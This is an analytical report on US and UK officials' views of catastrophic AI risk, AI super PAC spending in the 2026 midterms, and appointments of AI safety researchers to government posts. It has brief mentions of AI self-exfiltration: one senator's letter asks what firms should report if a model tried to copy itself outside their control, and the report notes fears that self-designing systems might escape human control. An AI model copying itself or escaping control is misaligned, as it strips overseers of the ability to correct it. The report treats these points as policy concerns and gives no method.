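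Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, and the charts exclude them. About 20 members seemed to take AGI seriously, with no obvious partisan split. The chart on existential risk looked mostly like noise, but a majority of the most concerned members were Democrats.

The author lists 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, an independent. The author describes seven of them, six Republicans and one Democrat, as mainly or only worried about losing a race with China. The other 14, nine Democrats, four Republicans and Sanders, showed at least some sign of concern about safety. In this small group, members of both parties believe AGI may come soon, but those who fear it are mostly Democrats. A study that counted every mention of AGI as concern would miss this partisan difference.

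The author says that summarising people's beliefs is subjective and noisy, that politicians often change their minds, and that AI tools wrote much of the code. Checks of many of the quotes found very few fabricated quotes and at least one minor mistake. The author also spot-checked GPT-4o's scores and found them reasonable, but warns that scores from language models are noisy.

Spot checks can catch gross errors, but they do not yield an error rate, and some of the entries look doubtful. The Republican Brett Guthrie is listed for a remark that winning the "war for AI" matters as much as the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency, which has nothing to do with AGI. The entry for another Republican, Dan Crenshaw, cites only a 2023 podcast in which he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. The interview alone does not show that Crenshaw agrees with Yudkowsky. If a few entries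 are wrong, the true number could easily be 15.

The 151 members without quotes may be indifferent, or may hold views they have not published. The list is about 4% of all 535 members, or 5% of the 384 whose statements Claude found. The study covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether either figure has risen. The author released the code, so someone could repeat the study, but they would have to use the same models and limit each search to statements from a single year.

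### How new vocabulary can look like a change of opinion

Any method of flagging statements makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of genuine catastrophic-risk statements that it flags. Its specificity is the share of other statements that it correctly leaves alone. Together they determine how many statements it flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

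Rearranging this gives a correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements, a dictionary flags 12%, and hand coding shows that it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The true rate is then (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 9.3%. The dictionary has caught about 75 of the 93 genuine statements and wrongly flagged about 45 of the other 907.

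The next year, officials are just as worried, but many now say "loss of control" instead of "existential risk". The dictionary lacks the new phrase, so its sensitivity drops to 0.50.

| | Year 1 (hypothetical) | Year 2 (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 9.3% | 9.3% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Flagged rate | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Corrected with year 1's error rates | 9.3% | 5.6% |
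| Corrected with each year's own error rates | 9.3% | 9.3% |

The flagged rate falls by almost a quarter although nobody has changed their mind. Correcting the second year with the first year's error rates would show an even larger fall, from 9.3% to 5.6%, so researchers need fresh hand coding every year.

Dictionary counts can also show a false increase. If "superintelligence" became a common word for any impressive AI product, a dictionary containing it would flag more statements that aren't about catastrophic risk. If specificity fell to 0.90 while sensitivity stayed at 0.80, the flagged rate would rise to 16.5% with no change in the true rate.

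When genuine catastrophic-risk statements are rare, their estimated rate is very sensitive to specificity. In the first year, a specificity of 0.93 would have implied a true rate of 6.8%, while 0.97 would have implied 11.7%. Coders therefore have to check many ordinary statements to estimate the rate precisely, and a quick count skips this tedious work.

### From "safety" to "superintelligence"

The vocabulary of AI policy did change between 2023 and 2026, though no single word simply replaced another.

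| Date | Speaker | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments including the United States and China, in the Bletchley Declaration | "safety risks"; "unintended issues of control" |
| 2024 | Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King | "extreme AI risks"; "catastrophic effects" |
| Summer 2025 | Members of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party | "AGI"; "superintelligence"; "loss of control" |
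| 13 May 2026 | 35 members of the House | "high-risk capabilities"; "capability jumps" |
| 13 May 2026 | Senator Jim Banks | "artificial superintelligence"; "loss of control" |
| August 2026 | Senators writing to the administration | "national security risk" |
| September 2026 | Senator Sanders | "superintelligence"; "losing control" |

"Safety" became less reliable as a search term in 2025, when the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and its US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But politicians still used the word, and MPs debated a motion about "AI safety" in December 2025, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard. "Security" is a poor substitute because officials also use it when discussing Chinese espionage, bank fraud and data protection.

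Officials may mention "AGI" out of ambition as much as fear. Congress Docket's summary of Senate bill S. 2604 describes a committee that would draw up a strategy for the Defense Department to adopt AGI with ethical guardrails, and would also study how to counter an enemy's AGI. A simple search for the term would count this bill alongside Krishnamoorthi's planned AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI systems to comply with human laws and values.

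Two letters from May 2026 show how much a count depends on vocabulary. Thirty-five House members from both parties sent the first to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross five weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company claimed the model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported 32 signatories, but the final text published by the Office of Representative Latta (2026) has 35 names. The members wanted a plan for handling the flaws, early access to such models for people who defend computer systems, and a way to monitor sudden jumps in AI capabilities.

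Their letter never uses the terms "existential", "extinction", "superintelligence", "AGI" or "loss of control". But the signatories wanted the government to watch for models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or do AI research themselves. AI safety advocates worry about automated research because systems that design their successors might escape human control. The members gave narrower reasons, such as the theft of models and the shorter time the government would have to respond. A coder applying the definition strictly would leave the letter out. Researchers could still count it under a separate "dangerous capabilities" code, which would cover statements that describe the means of a catastrophe without mentioning the catastrophe.

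A letter that needs 35 signatures from two parties has to use language that every signatory accepts, so its wording does not show what each one believes and probably understates the concern of the most worried. Five of the signatories (Beyer, Foster, Krishnamoorthi, Lieu and Moran) are on the January list of members who take AGI seriously and show concern about safety. Don Beyer said in 2024 that Congress could not afford to ignore experts who worry about "the end of humanity".

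Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Cairncross and four other officials on the same day and also cited Mythos. He raised "loss of control to AI systems themselves" and asked what companies should report if a model tried to copy itself outside their control (Office of Senator Banks, *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight*, 2026). A dictionary would flag his letter and miss the other, counting one official instead of 36. But Banks also insisted that America must reach automated AI research before China, and dismissed calls for an arms-control agreement. MIRI would welcome his description of the danger but oppose much of his response, so coders should record the risk and the proposed remedy separately.

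Officials' language may also be changing because they increasingly use AI to write. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) found that punctuation in congressional press releases changed rapidly between 2021 and 2025. This is consistent with AI-assisted drafting but cannot show who or what wrote any particular release. Decker's *Who Uses AI in Congress?* analysed the entire Congressional Record and concluded that AI use was widespread. It spread largely as staff moved between offices, and it had no effect on the content of bills. AI-written speeches were more socially progressive than others, even after Decker controlled for the legislator's ideology. If language models also favour certain phrases about AI risk, those phrases could become more common in speeches even if no advocate or event persuaded the speakers.

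### What surveys of officials add

New vocabulary affects surveys much less than it affects counts of language in officials' statements, because researchers can ask everyone the same question. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 elected US local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, while the share expecting a positive effect fell from 37% to 22%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, with a larger increase among Republicans (43% to 68%) than among Democrats (75% to 84%).

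Chance alone does not easily explain changes this large. Officials became more worried about AI in the months after FTX's collapse, when the safety movement was supposedly losing credibility. This does not settle the dispute over FTX, because ChatGPT also appeared between the two surveys, and a negative view of AI's long-term effects may reflect fears about jobs or surveillance. The surveys also covered local officials, who do not vote on federal law.

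State legislators' views before ChatGPT are less certain. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021 and received responses from 129 offices, about 2%. Respondents resembled legislators as a whole, except that slightly more were Republicans, but they may have been unusually interested in AI. Even if the sample were random, another survey of the same size would have to show a change of about 12 percentage points for researchers to be reasonably confident that opinion had moved.

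### Whose words officials repeat

Officials sometimes declare their sources. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative peer, thanked ControlAI for its support when he opened a House of Lords debate on the control of advanced AI on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt did the same on 29 January in a debate on a moratorium on superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Hunt had asked about superintelligence on 26 January, and Baroness Berger, who leads ControlAI's campaign, asked about it on 3 February.

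Much of any count of "superintelligence" in Hansard for those four weeks would therefore be due to one group and three peers. The count would also include the replies that ministers had to give. On 26 January the government replied that the definition of superintelligence, and whether anyone could achieve it, remained subject to debate (text in Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). This reply takes no position on the risk, and the minister would probably not have used the word that day without Hunt's question. Researchers should count such replies separately from statements that officials choose to make.

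Footnotes can also help trace where officials got their material. The letter from the 35 House members has 13 footnotes. Four cite Anthropic or OpenAI, four cite news reports, three cite government documents and two cite the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation. None cites an AI safety group under the narrow definition. These citations suggest that the companies and the press supplied most of the members' material, but footnotes would not show whether an advocacy group suggested the letter or commented on a draft.

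Politicians who talk about catastrophe often cite the people who build AI. In a letter to company leaders in August 2026, Sanders cited the companies' own top scientists and Yoshua Bengio. When he announced a bill to ban superintelligence in September, he began by saying that the companies' leaders acknowledged they were losing control of their technology (Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026)). Days later he seized on a warning from the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, as Common Dreams reported. Berger and Banks have also cited the companies' admissions of danger.

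Advocates may still have persuaded officials who quote AI executives. A warning from a company that profits from AI is more convincing than one from a campaigner, so campaigners have good reason to pass on the company's warning. The best-known example is the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction that the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group, organised in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, so an official who later quotes them may be repeating words that advocates wrote.

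Timing can help separate these causes. *Setting the AI Agenda* classified its Swedish articles by their authors' affiliations, and researchers could do the same to find out who adopted a phrase first. If advocates used it for months before executives did, and politicians adopted it only after the executives, it probably reached the politicians at least partly through the companies. Rare phrases work better for this than "superintelligence", which all sides now use.

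News affects all officials at once, whereas briefings reach only some. Suppose that 5% of lawmakers used catastrophic-risk language before the AI attacks of summer 2026, whether or not ControlAI had briefed them, and that afterwards 15% of the unbriefed lawmakers and 25% of the briefed ones used it. The ten-point rise among the unbriefed estimates the effect of the news. The additional ten-point rise among the briefed may be due to ControlAI, or to differences between lawmakers who accept a briefing and those who do not.

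## Election spending and candidates' results

What officials say about AI depends partly on who holds office, and in 2026 several groups spent heavily to influence who won. They worked mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts of money. The Los Angeles Times traces that freedom to *Citizens United*, a 2010 Supreme Court decision.

Leading the Future has an arm for each party, Think Big and American Mission. In October a new committee, Building the Future, began advertising alongside them for candidates who favour data centres. Public First, the network that wants stricter rules, has Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans. Guardrails Alliance started in June to counter Leading the Future and similar groups.

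*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to the network's non-profit, Public First Action, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. That condition may make little difference, because Anthropic's money can cover the group's other costs and free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million.

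### Why the spending totals differ

NDTV Profit reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the midterms, compared with the $63 million or more that Public First claims. The network's spending on federal candidates was much lower, at $37.3 million in 50 House and Senate races as of 22 November, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports $27.4 million for the primaries alone, and Stan reports about $10 million for the general election, which together almost equal White's total.

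The other $17 million or so may include spending on state races, such as Byron Donalds's in Florida, and on issue advertising, which promotes a cause without endorsing a candidate. Truthdig's *Data Center Group Spent Millions to Influence Ohio Election* reports that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to the network, spent over $5 million on such advertisements in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas. The Ohio advertisements praised data centres during a fiercely contested Senate race but backed neither candidate.

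Public First's total has a similar gap. According to Stan's report, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on House and Senate races. Subtracting Leading the Future's share leaves about $42 million for the others, so at least $21 million of Public First's $63 million probably went to things the tracker does not count. The federal totals also leave out at least $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, that had gone into state races by August, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

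It is easy to count money twice when adding up the committees' own filings. Koltai (2026) found in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that Public First PAC had passed $4 million of its $4.4 million in reported spending to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which then spent it on campaigns.

Double counting may also have inflated Leading the Future's reported income. Truthdig puts its receipts at almost $126 million, including $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and another $50 million from their firm. Citation Needed puts them at $75.1 million and appears to treat the founders' gifts and the firm's as the same $50 million. The lower figure fits the network's accounts better. The network spent at least $54 million and, Stan reports, had just over $20 million left, so receipts of $126 million would leave about $50 million unexplained.

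Totals for a single race also rose as late reports came in. White's post-election count showed nearly $4.1 million in AI spending for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Stan reported $4.8 million the next day, and the tracker's total had reached $5.2 million by 22 November.

### Wins above expectation

Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won (85%), compared with ten of Public First's 17 (59%). Two of Leading the Future's races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's in Mississippi, have not been called and could raise its total to 43 (90%). Its total does not include the defeat of Alex Bores, because it opposed him. Citation Needed's *Elections* counts a goal as achieved if a candidate the group supports wins or one it opposes loses. By that rule, Leading the Future would have at least 42 successes out of 49.

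Most of these successes were easy to predict. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White uses the Cook Political Report's race ratings in *Election results* to separate contested races from safe seats. White counts races rated "Toss-up" or "Lean" as competitive, and records whether the money helped the favourite or the underdog in races rated "Likely" or "Solid".

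A better measure than the win rate is the number of wins above expectation:

wins above expectation = actual wins − sum of each candidate's chance of winning before the spending

A group that picks strong favourites can expect many wins even if it spends nothing. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) examines 39 candidates whom the advocacy group Stand With Crypto endorsed in 2024. Forecasts gave 27 of them at least a 90% chance of winning and about five more at least 75%. Those 32 alone should have produced 28 wins.

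Two hypothetical networks show how the measure can reverse a ranking.

| | Network A (hypothetical) | Network B (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates' chances | Eight at 95%, two at 40% | Six at 50%, four at 25% |
| Expected wins | 7.6 + 0.8 = 8.4 | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| Actual wins | 8 | 6 |
| Win rate | 80% | 60% |
| Wins above expectation | −0.4 | +2 |

Network B did better relative to its chances, but two extra wins could easily be luck. If the ten races were independent, its total would typically vary by about 1.5 wins either way.

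However, races are not independent when one party does well across the country. If all of Network B's candidates were Democrats, and a national swing raised the chances of those at 50% to 65% and those at 25% to 40%, the network's expected wins would rise to 5.5, leaving only half a win unexplained.

The 2026 swing to the Democrats was large enough to matter in this way. Democrats won the Senate race in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. The table, based on White's account and later results, shows six competitive contests in which Leading the Future, Public First or Guardrails Alliance took a side.

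| Contest | AI groups' spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Democrat |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future, over $500,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican); Guardrails Alliance, over $1 million against him | Democrat |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Democrat |
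| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Democrat |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Democrat |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Republican |

A group that always opposed the Republican would have got the result it wanted in five of the six races, regardless of its views on AI. Party also explains the record of Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that backed losing Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas.

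Public First's low win rate is therefore due in large part to its choice of Republicans. Its summer record was much better. According to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, every candidate Public First had supported by then, except Bores, had won a primary.

Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against the Democrat Jimmy Gomez in California's 34th district and $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. This result is more interesting because a swing to the Democrats does not explain why a sitting Democrat lost. But Gomez may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI, and one upset is too little evidence to separate the group's effect from luck.

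White's ratings alone are not enough to calculate wins above expectation for the two main networks. Cook's ratings date from 20 October for the Senate and 23 October for the House, after much of the advertising had run, so they may already reflect its effect. Earlier forecasts would avoid that problem but miss later changes in the national mood. Researchers could adjust the earlier forecasts by the average change in similar districts where AI groups spent nothing.

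### Advertisements that never mentioned AI

A victory would be better evidence that voters support a network's AI policy if the network's advertisements had told them what that policy was. Koltai examined more than 300 online video advertising campaigns. Think Big said the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams had fought back against Trump's MAGA movement, while American Mission called the Texas Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's committees likewise tailored their Texas advertisements to each party's voters, and none of these examples mentioned AI.

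Most of the at least 175 advertisements that the Tech Oversight Project had catalogued by August did not discuss AI either. The closest Leading the Future's first advertisement for Gober came to discussing AI was a phrase about "promoting American technology investment" (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

Political ads that don't mention AI can help elect a sympathetic candidate, who may then be grateful to the network that paid for them. They can't create a mandate for the network's AI policy, because voters never heard about it. The network may have left AI out because it expected the subject to lose votes, or because local party messages tested better.

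### The New York primary

In the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, by contrast, both networks spent heavily on the same candidate, Bores, and their advertisements discussed AI. Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety law, entered the race in October 2025 to succeed the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. An early advertisement against him argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules (WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*).

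Later advertisements attacked his trustworthiness. The Los Angeles Times reports that they cited his support from technology billionaires, including $100,000 that Sam Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent to help him in 2022. More than three years after FTX collapsed, opponents of an AI safety candidate evidently still thought the connection could hurt him, but the advertisements don't show whether it cost him votes.

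According to Sledge's analysis of federal filings, the Leading the Future and Public First networks spent a combined $21.3 million. If about $8 million of that was Leading the Future's spending against Bores, Public First spent nearer $13 million than the reported $15 million. Other committees also helped Bores. You Can Push Back, launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million. Dream NYC, whose largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, spent more than $1.7 million. Together with Public First's reported $15 million, these sums come close to the $19 million Fortune reported for the whole pro-safety side.

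Bores finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June. To measure the spending's effect, a researcher needs to know how Bores would have done without it, and the networks' own polls are a poor guide. *Transformer's Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports a Public First poll from March that put Bores first with 20%, one point ahead of Lasher. Leading the Future's poll gave Bores 11% and Lasher 6%.

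Prediction markets, where people bet on the result, already gave Lasher a large lead in March. The two networks had spent only $2.55 million by then. If the markets were right, Bores was already likely to lose before most of the money was spent, so his defeat is weak evidence that the attacks worked.

The result is also only weak evidence that the spending for him failed. WUWM reported shortly before the vote that the advertising seemed mainly to have raised his profile in a crowded field. He might have finished lower without it. The two campaigns could also have cancelled each other out, as rival lobbyists' efforts can.

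Even if Leading the Future did decide the race, it may have gained little on policy, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The policy effect of campaign money depends on both the contest and the candidates:

expected policy effect = change in the chance of winning × difference in how the two candidates would vote

Suppose the attacks cut Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, and that he would have voted for ten AI safety bills and Lasher for nine. The expected loss is 0.2 of a vote. In a contest where the rivals differ on six bills, a shift of only five points would have a larger expected effect, 0.3 of a vote. This calculation leaves out any bills Bores might have written and any effect his defeat had as a warning to other politicians.

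The effects on fundraising are better documented. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days before 30 June, a period that includes the primary, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against the other side's spending. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later backed out of a planned $25 million gift to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. In October the network's only named Democratic funder, Ron Conway, said he would not donate again. The network's expensive electoral success may therefore have weakened it.

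### Wiener and Rutinel

Two other state lawmakers who wrote AI laws, California's Scott Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in the House. Public First helped both, though it spent far less than it did on Bores. It transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener and spent about $600,000 against Rutinel's opponent, Gabe Evans. Bores received the most help of the three and lost. Networks tend to spend most where they fear defeat, so his loss does not mean that the money hurt his campaign.

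Rutinel's victory could have changed policy more than Wiener's. Rutinel unseated a Republican, Evans, and Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reported that he had made his work on AI law central to his campaign. But Evans had won the district by less than one percentage point in 2024, so a small national swing would probably have been enough to unseat him. Larsen's super PAC may have mattered more earlier, when it spent $977,000 to help Rutinel win the Democratic nomination.

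Wiener ran in San Francisco, which reliably elects Democrats, so the swing does not explain his success. Public First's money could have made a difference only if he was at risk of losing to another candidate the city's voters would accept. That candidate might well have supported AI regulation too. As in Manhattan, the policy effect would then depend on how much more Wiener does in Congress than an ordinary supporter of regulation would.

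The three races show that a candidate can write an AI safety law and still win. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, also won his state Senate race after campaigning against AI super PACs, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

### What the two sides claim

Public First's co-founder Brad Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". He told Miller and colleagues that Graham's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you", and that politicians of both parties will need to be critical of technology in 2028. Shaunna Thomas, who founded Guardrails Alliance, credited a revolt against data centres.

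Exit polls support part of this. In NBC's, two-thirds of voters said AI will do society more harm than good, and according to ynet's exit-poll figure, 56% called AI and data centres decisive or central. These results make it plausible that a close association with the AI industry lost candidates votes, but they don't show how many. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, did call her "Data Center Darline". But Andrews also campaigned for phone-free schools and better protection for children online, and Democrats won Senate races in Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Kansas that year.

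To isolate the effect of AI as an issue, researchers could compare Democrats who campaigned against data centres with Democrats in similar districts who did not, and check whether the first group gained more votes relative to the party's 2024 result. Even a clear difference would mainly be evidence about how voters respond to data centres, not to the risk of catastrophe from AI.

Leading the Future can cite its 41 winners and Bores's defeat as evidence that its spending works. It says it concentrated on primaries because money does more there to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI, and it plans to spend again in 2028. Nathan Calvin of Encode noted that the network did not celebrate when Bores lost, and took this as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat. The network might also have kept quiet to avoid further anger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in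 October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Sledge's sources think the network avoided contested races in the autumn because it had discovered how unpopular AI was. But Miller and colleagues report that both networks largely withdrew from general elections, and Carson had earlier planned to spend in 50 to 60 races. Voters' dislike of the industry would not by itself explain why a group that campaigns for stricter rules also held back, unless the group feared that voters would object to any money connected with an AI company.

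### Evidence of influence since the election

The Congress elected in November does not meet until January 2027, so there are no votes or committee posts yet to compare with the spending. The evidence since the election is mainly statements, and most are consistent with what the politicians already thought.

Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, narrowly won her primary in March with more than $1.6 million in help from a Public First committee. Two days after the general election, she promised to regulate AI chatbots and demand "federal transparency, accountability, and technical standards". This is close to what Public First wants, but she co-chairs a commission on AI that House Democrats announced in December 2025, before the primary, so the network may have chosen a candidate who already agreed with it. It gave a similar reason for backing Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who it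 said had "worked the issue".

The same applies to members who called for action against the industry. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said after the election that protecting people from "AI billionaires" must be a top priority for the new House majority. He had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, so his statement does not show that the election changed his mind, but his party's majority makes it easier for him to get a hearing or a vote.

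Candidates backed by Leading the Future talked about AI in different ways. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", which is roughly the network's position. McAdams, who received $1.1 million in support, warned that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails. His language sounds like Public First's, but a supporter of federal guardrails can still vote to override state laws, as Leading the Future wants.

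A vote on preemption would therefore be a much better test than another statement, because the two networks want opposite results. Researchers should record what each member said about state AI laws before the spending began. They could then check whether members who received help moved towards their funder's position more than similar members who received none. Wiener and Rutinel have no record in Congress, so researchers would have to use their votes and bills as state legislators as the starting point. The same method works for committee posts if researchers compare members of the same party and seniority, because the change of majority will give many Democrats better posts whether or not an AI group supported them.

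## Appointments of AI risk researchers to government posts

Appointed officials test AI models, advise ministers and write many of the rules. When a government gives one of these posts to a researcher who worries about AI catastrophe, the appointment can be interpreted in three ways. It may shape later policy, if the appointee makes decisions another official would not have. It may result from earlier influence, if advocates had already persuaded a minister to take the risk seriously and the minister then wanted someone to work on it. Or the government may simply have needed a scarce skill, since few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and many of them learned at AI safety organisations or AI companies.

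Each interpretation of these appointments predicts something different. If appointees cause policy, decisions should change when they arrive and again when they leave. If appointments result from advocates' influence, the officials who made them should have heard from advocates beforehand and passed over equally skilled candidates without ties to those advocates. If governments are hiring expertise, even an administration hostile to the AI safety movement should recruit from it.

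### What to record

To compare these explanations, researchers need to know the post's legal powers, who made the appointment, the appointee's earlier employers and stated views, how long they served and who succeeded them.

An appointee's stated views are easy to misreport. Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute* relays a description of Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as predicting a 50% chance that AI development ends in "doom". In his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, Christiano had given a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI. If catastrophic risk is defined as loss of control only, a coder should use the 22% figure.

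Appointees' views change, so researchers should record the views they held on the day of appointment. David Sacks, President Trump's first AI adviser, wrote in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives" had been wrong. By October 2026 he had backed the AI companies' warnings and the idea of slowing down, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). But he also told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", so he may have opposed any law that would make them slow down.

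The table covers the main technical and advisory posts in the United Kingdom and the United States. The British taskforce that Ian Hogarth chaired became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US AI Safety Institute.

| Date | Appointee and post | Appointed by | Background at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
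| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth, chair of the UK Foundation Model Taskforce | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary | Technology investor who had called for slowing the race to "God-like AI" | Stayed as chair when Labour took office |
| Late 2023 | Jade Leung, UK taskforce | The taskforce | OpenAI; co-founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI | Chief technology officer; also the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |
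| February 2024 | Elizabeth Kelly, director, US institute | Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo | White House economic adviser | Left in February 2025; later joined Anthropic |
| Early 2024 | Geoffrey Irving, research director, UK institute | The institute | Safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Became chief scientist |
| April 2024 | Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, US institute | Raimondo | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; formerly at OpenAI | The institute became CAISI in June 2025 |
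| December 2024 | David Sacks, White House AI and crypto "czar" | President-elect Trump | Venture capitalist, sceptical of catastrophic risk | Left in 2026 to co-chair an advisory council |
| April 2026 | Collin Burns, director, CAISI | Commerce Department | Alignment researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic | Out within days |
| April 2026 | Chris Fall, director, CAISI | Commerce Department | Science administrator | Resigned in July |
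| July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director, CAISI | Commerce Department | Director of CAISI's parent agency | No permanent director by 8 November |
| October 2026 | Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force | President Trump | Director of national intelligence; opposes a pause | Also due to fill in as national cyber director |

### Expertise, patrons and vetoes

Hogarth, Leung and Irving all kept their British government roles when Labour replaced the Conservatives in 2024, but this is weak evidence of the movement's standing because British officials normally stay when the government changes. Leung's promotion to prime minister's adviser is more informative, since a new government chose her, though she had by then spent almost two years testing models for the state and was an obvious candidate on expertise alone. The pool of candidates was also small, and Irving and Christiano had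 written a well-known paper on AI safety together in 2018 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Their later government posts could equally reflect a network of friends or a shortage of specialists.

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US institute's parent agency, had threatened to resign over Christiano's appointment because they feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on at least two anonymous sources and attributed the choice directly to Raimondo. If that is correct, a researcher looking for earlier influence should start by finding out whom Raimondo had met.

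Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment a month later, along with four others. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists seven leaders, and Christiano is the only one whose description includes work for an AI safety organisation. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records that the director, Kelly, was a special assistant to the president for economic policy. Some critics wrongly wrote as though Christiano ran the institute.

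The Burns case is the best evidence for the expertise explanation. Trump's Commerce Department had dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and its secretary, Howard Lutnick, had complained of regulation under the guise of national security. The department still chose Burns, an alignment researcher from Anthropic, which was then in open dispute with the Pentagon. AI safety groups seem unlikely to have had enough influence over that department to get him the job.

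Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House acted once it realised he had worked there. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports instead that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining when the department selected Fall. An official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

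Burns's removal is weak evidence about whether the FTX and OpenAI affairs had discredited AI safety researchers in general. The reported objection was to a particular company, not to effective altruism or to his research. His opponents also had more power than Christiano's, since the White House could overrule the department, whereas NIST staff could only threaten to leave. The difference between the two cases therefore may not mean that ties to the movement had become more damaging by 2026.

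Fall's departure is harder to interpret. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary, but in the April statement quoted by Mitchell, the department called him the next director and mentioned no time limit. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall had held senior research posts at the Energy Department and the Office of Naval Research. Replacing Burns with Fall therefore removed an ally of the movement without giving the post to an opponent.

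A table of leaders also omits the people below them. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the US institute's staff were still on probation in February 2025, which left them exposed to mass layoffs. The table also omits powerful officials who were not appointed to work on AI. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, helped to reopen contact with Anthropic after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised concerns about what its Mythos model could do to the financial sector.

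### Fellows paid by outside funders

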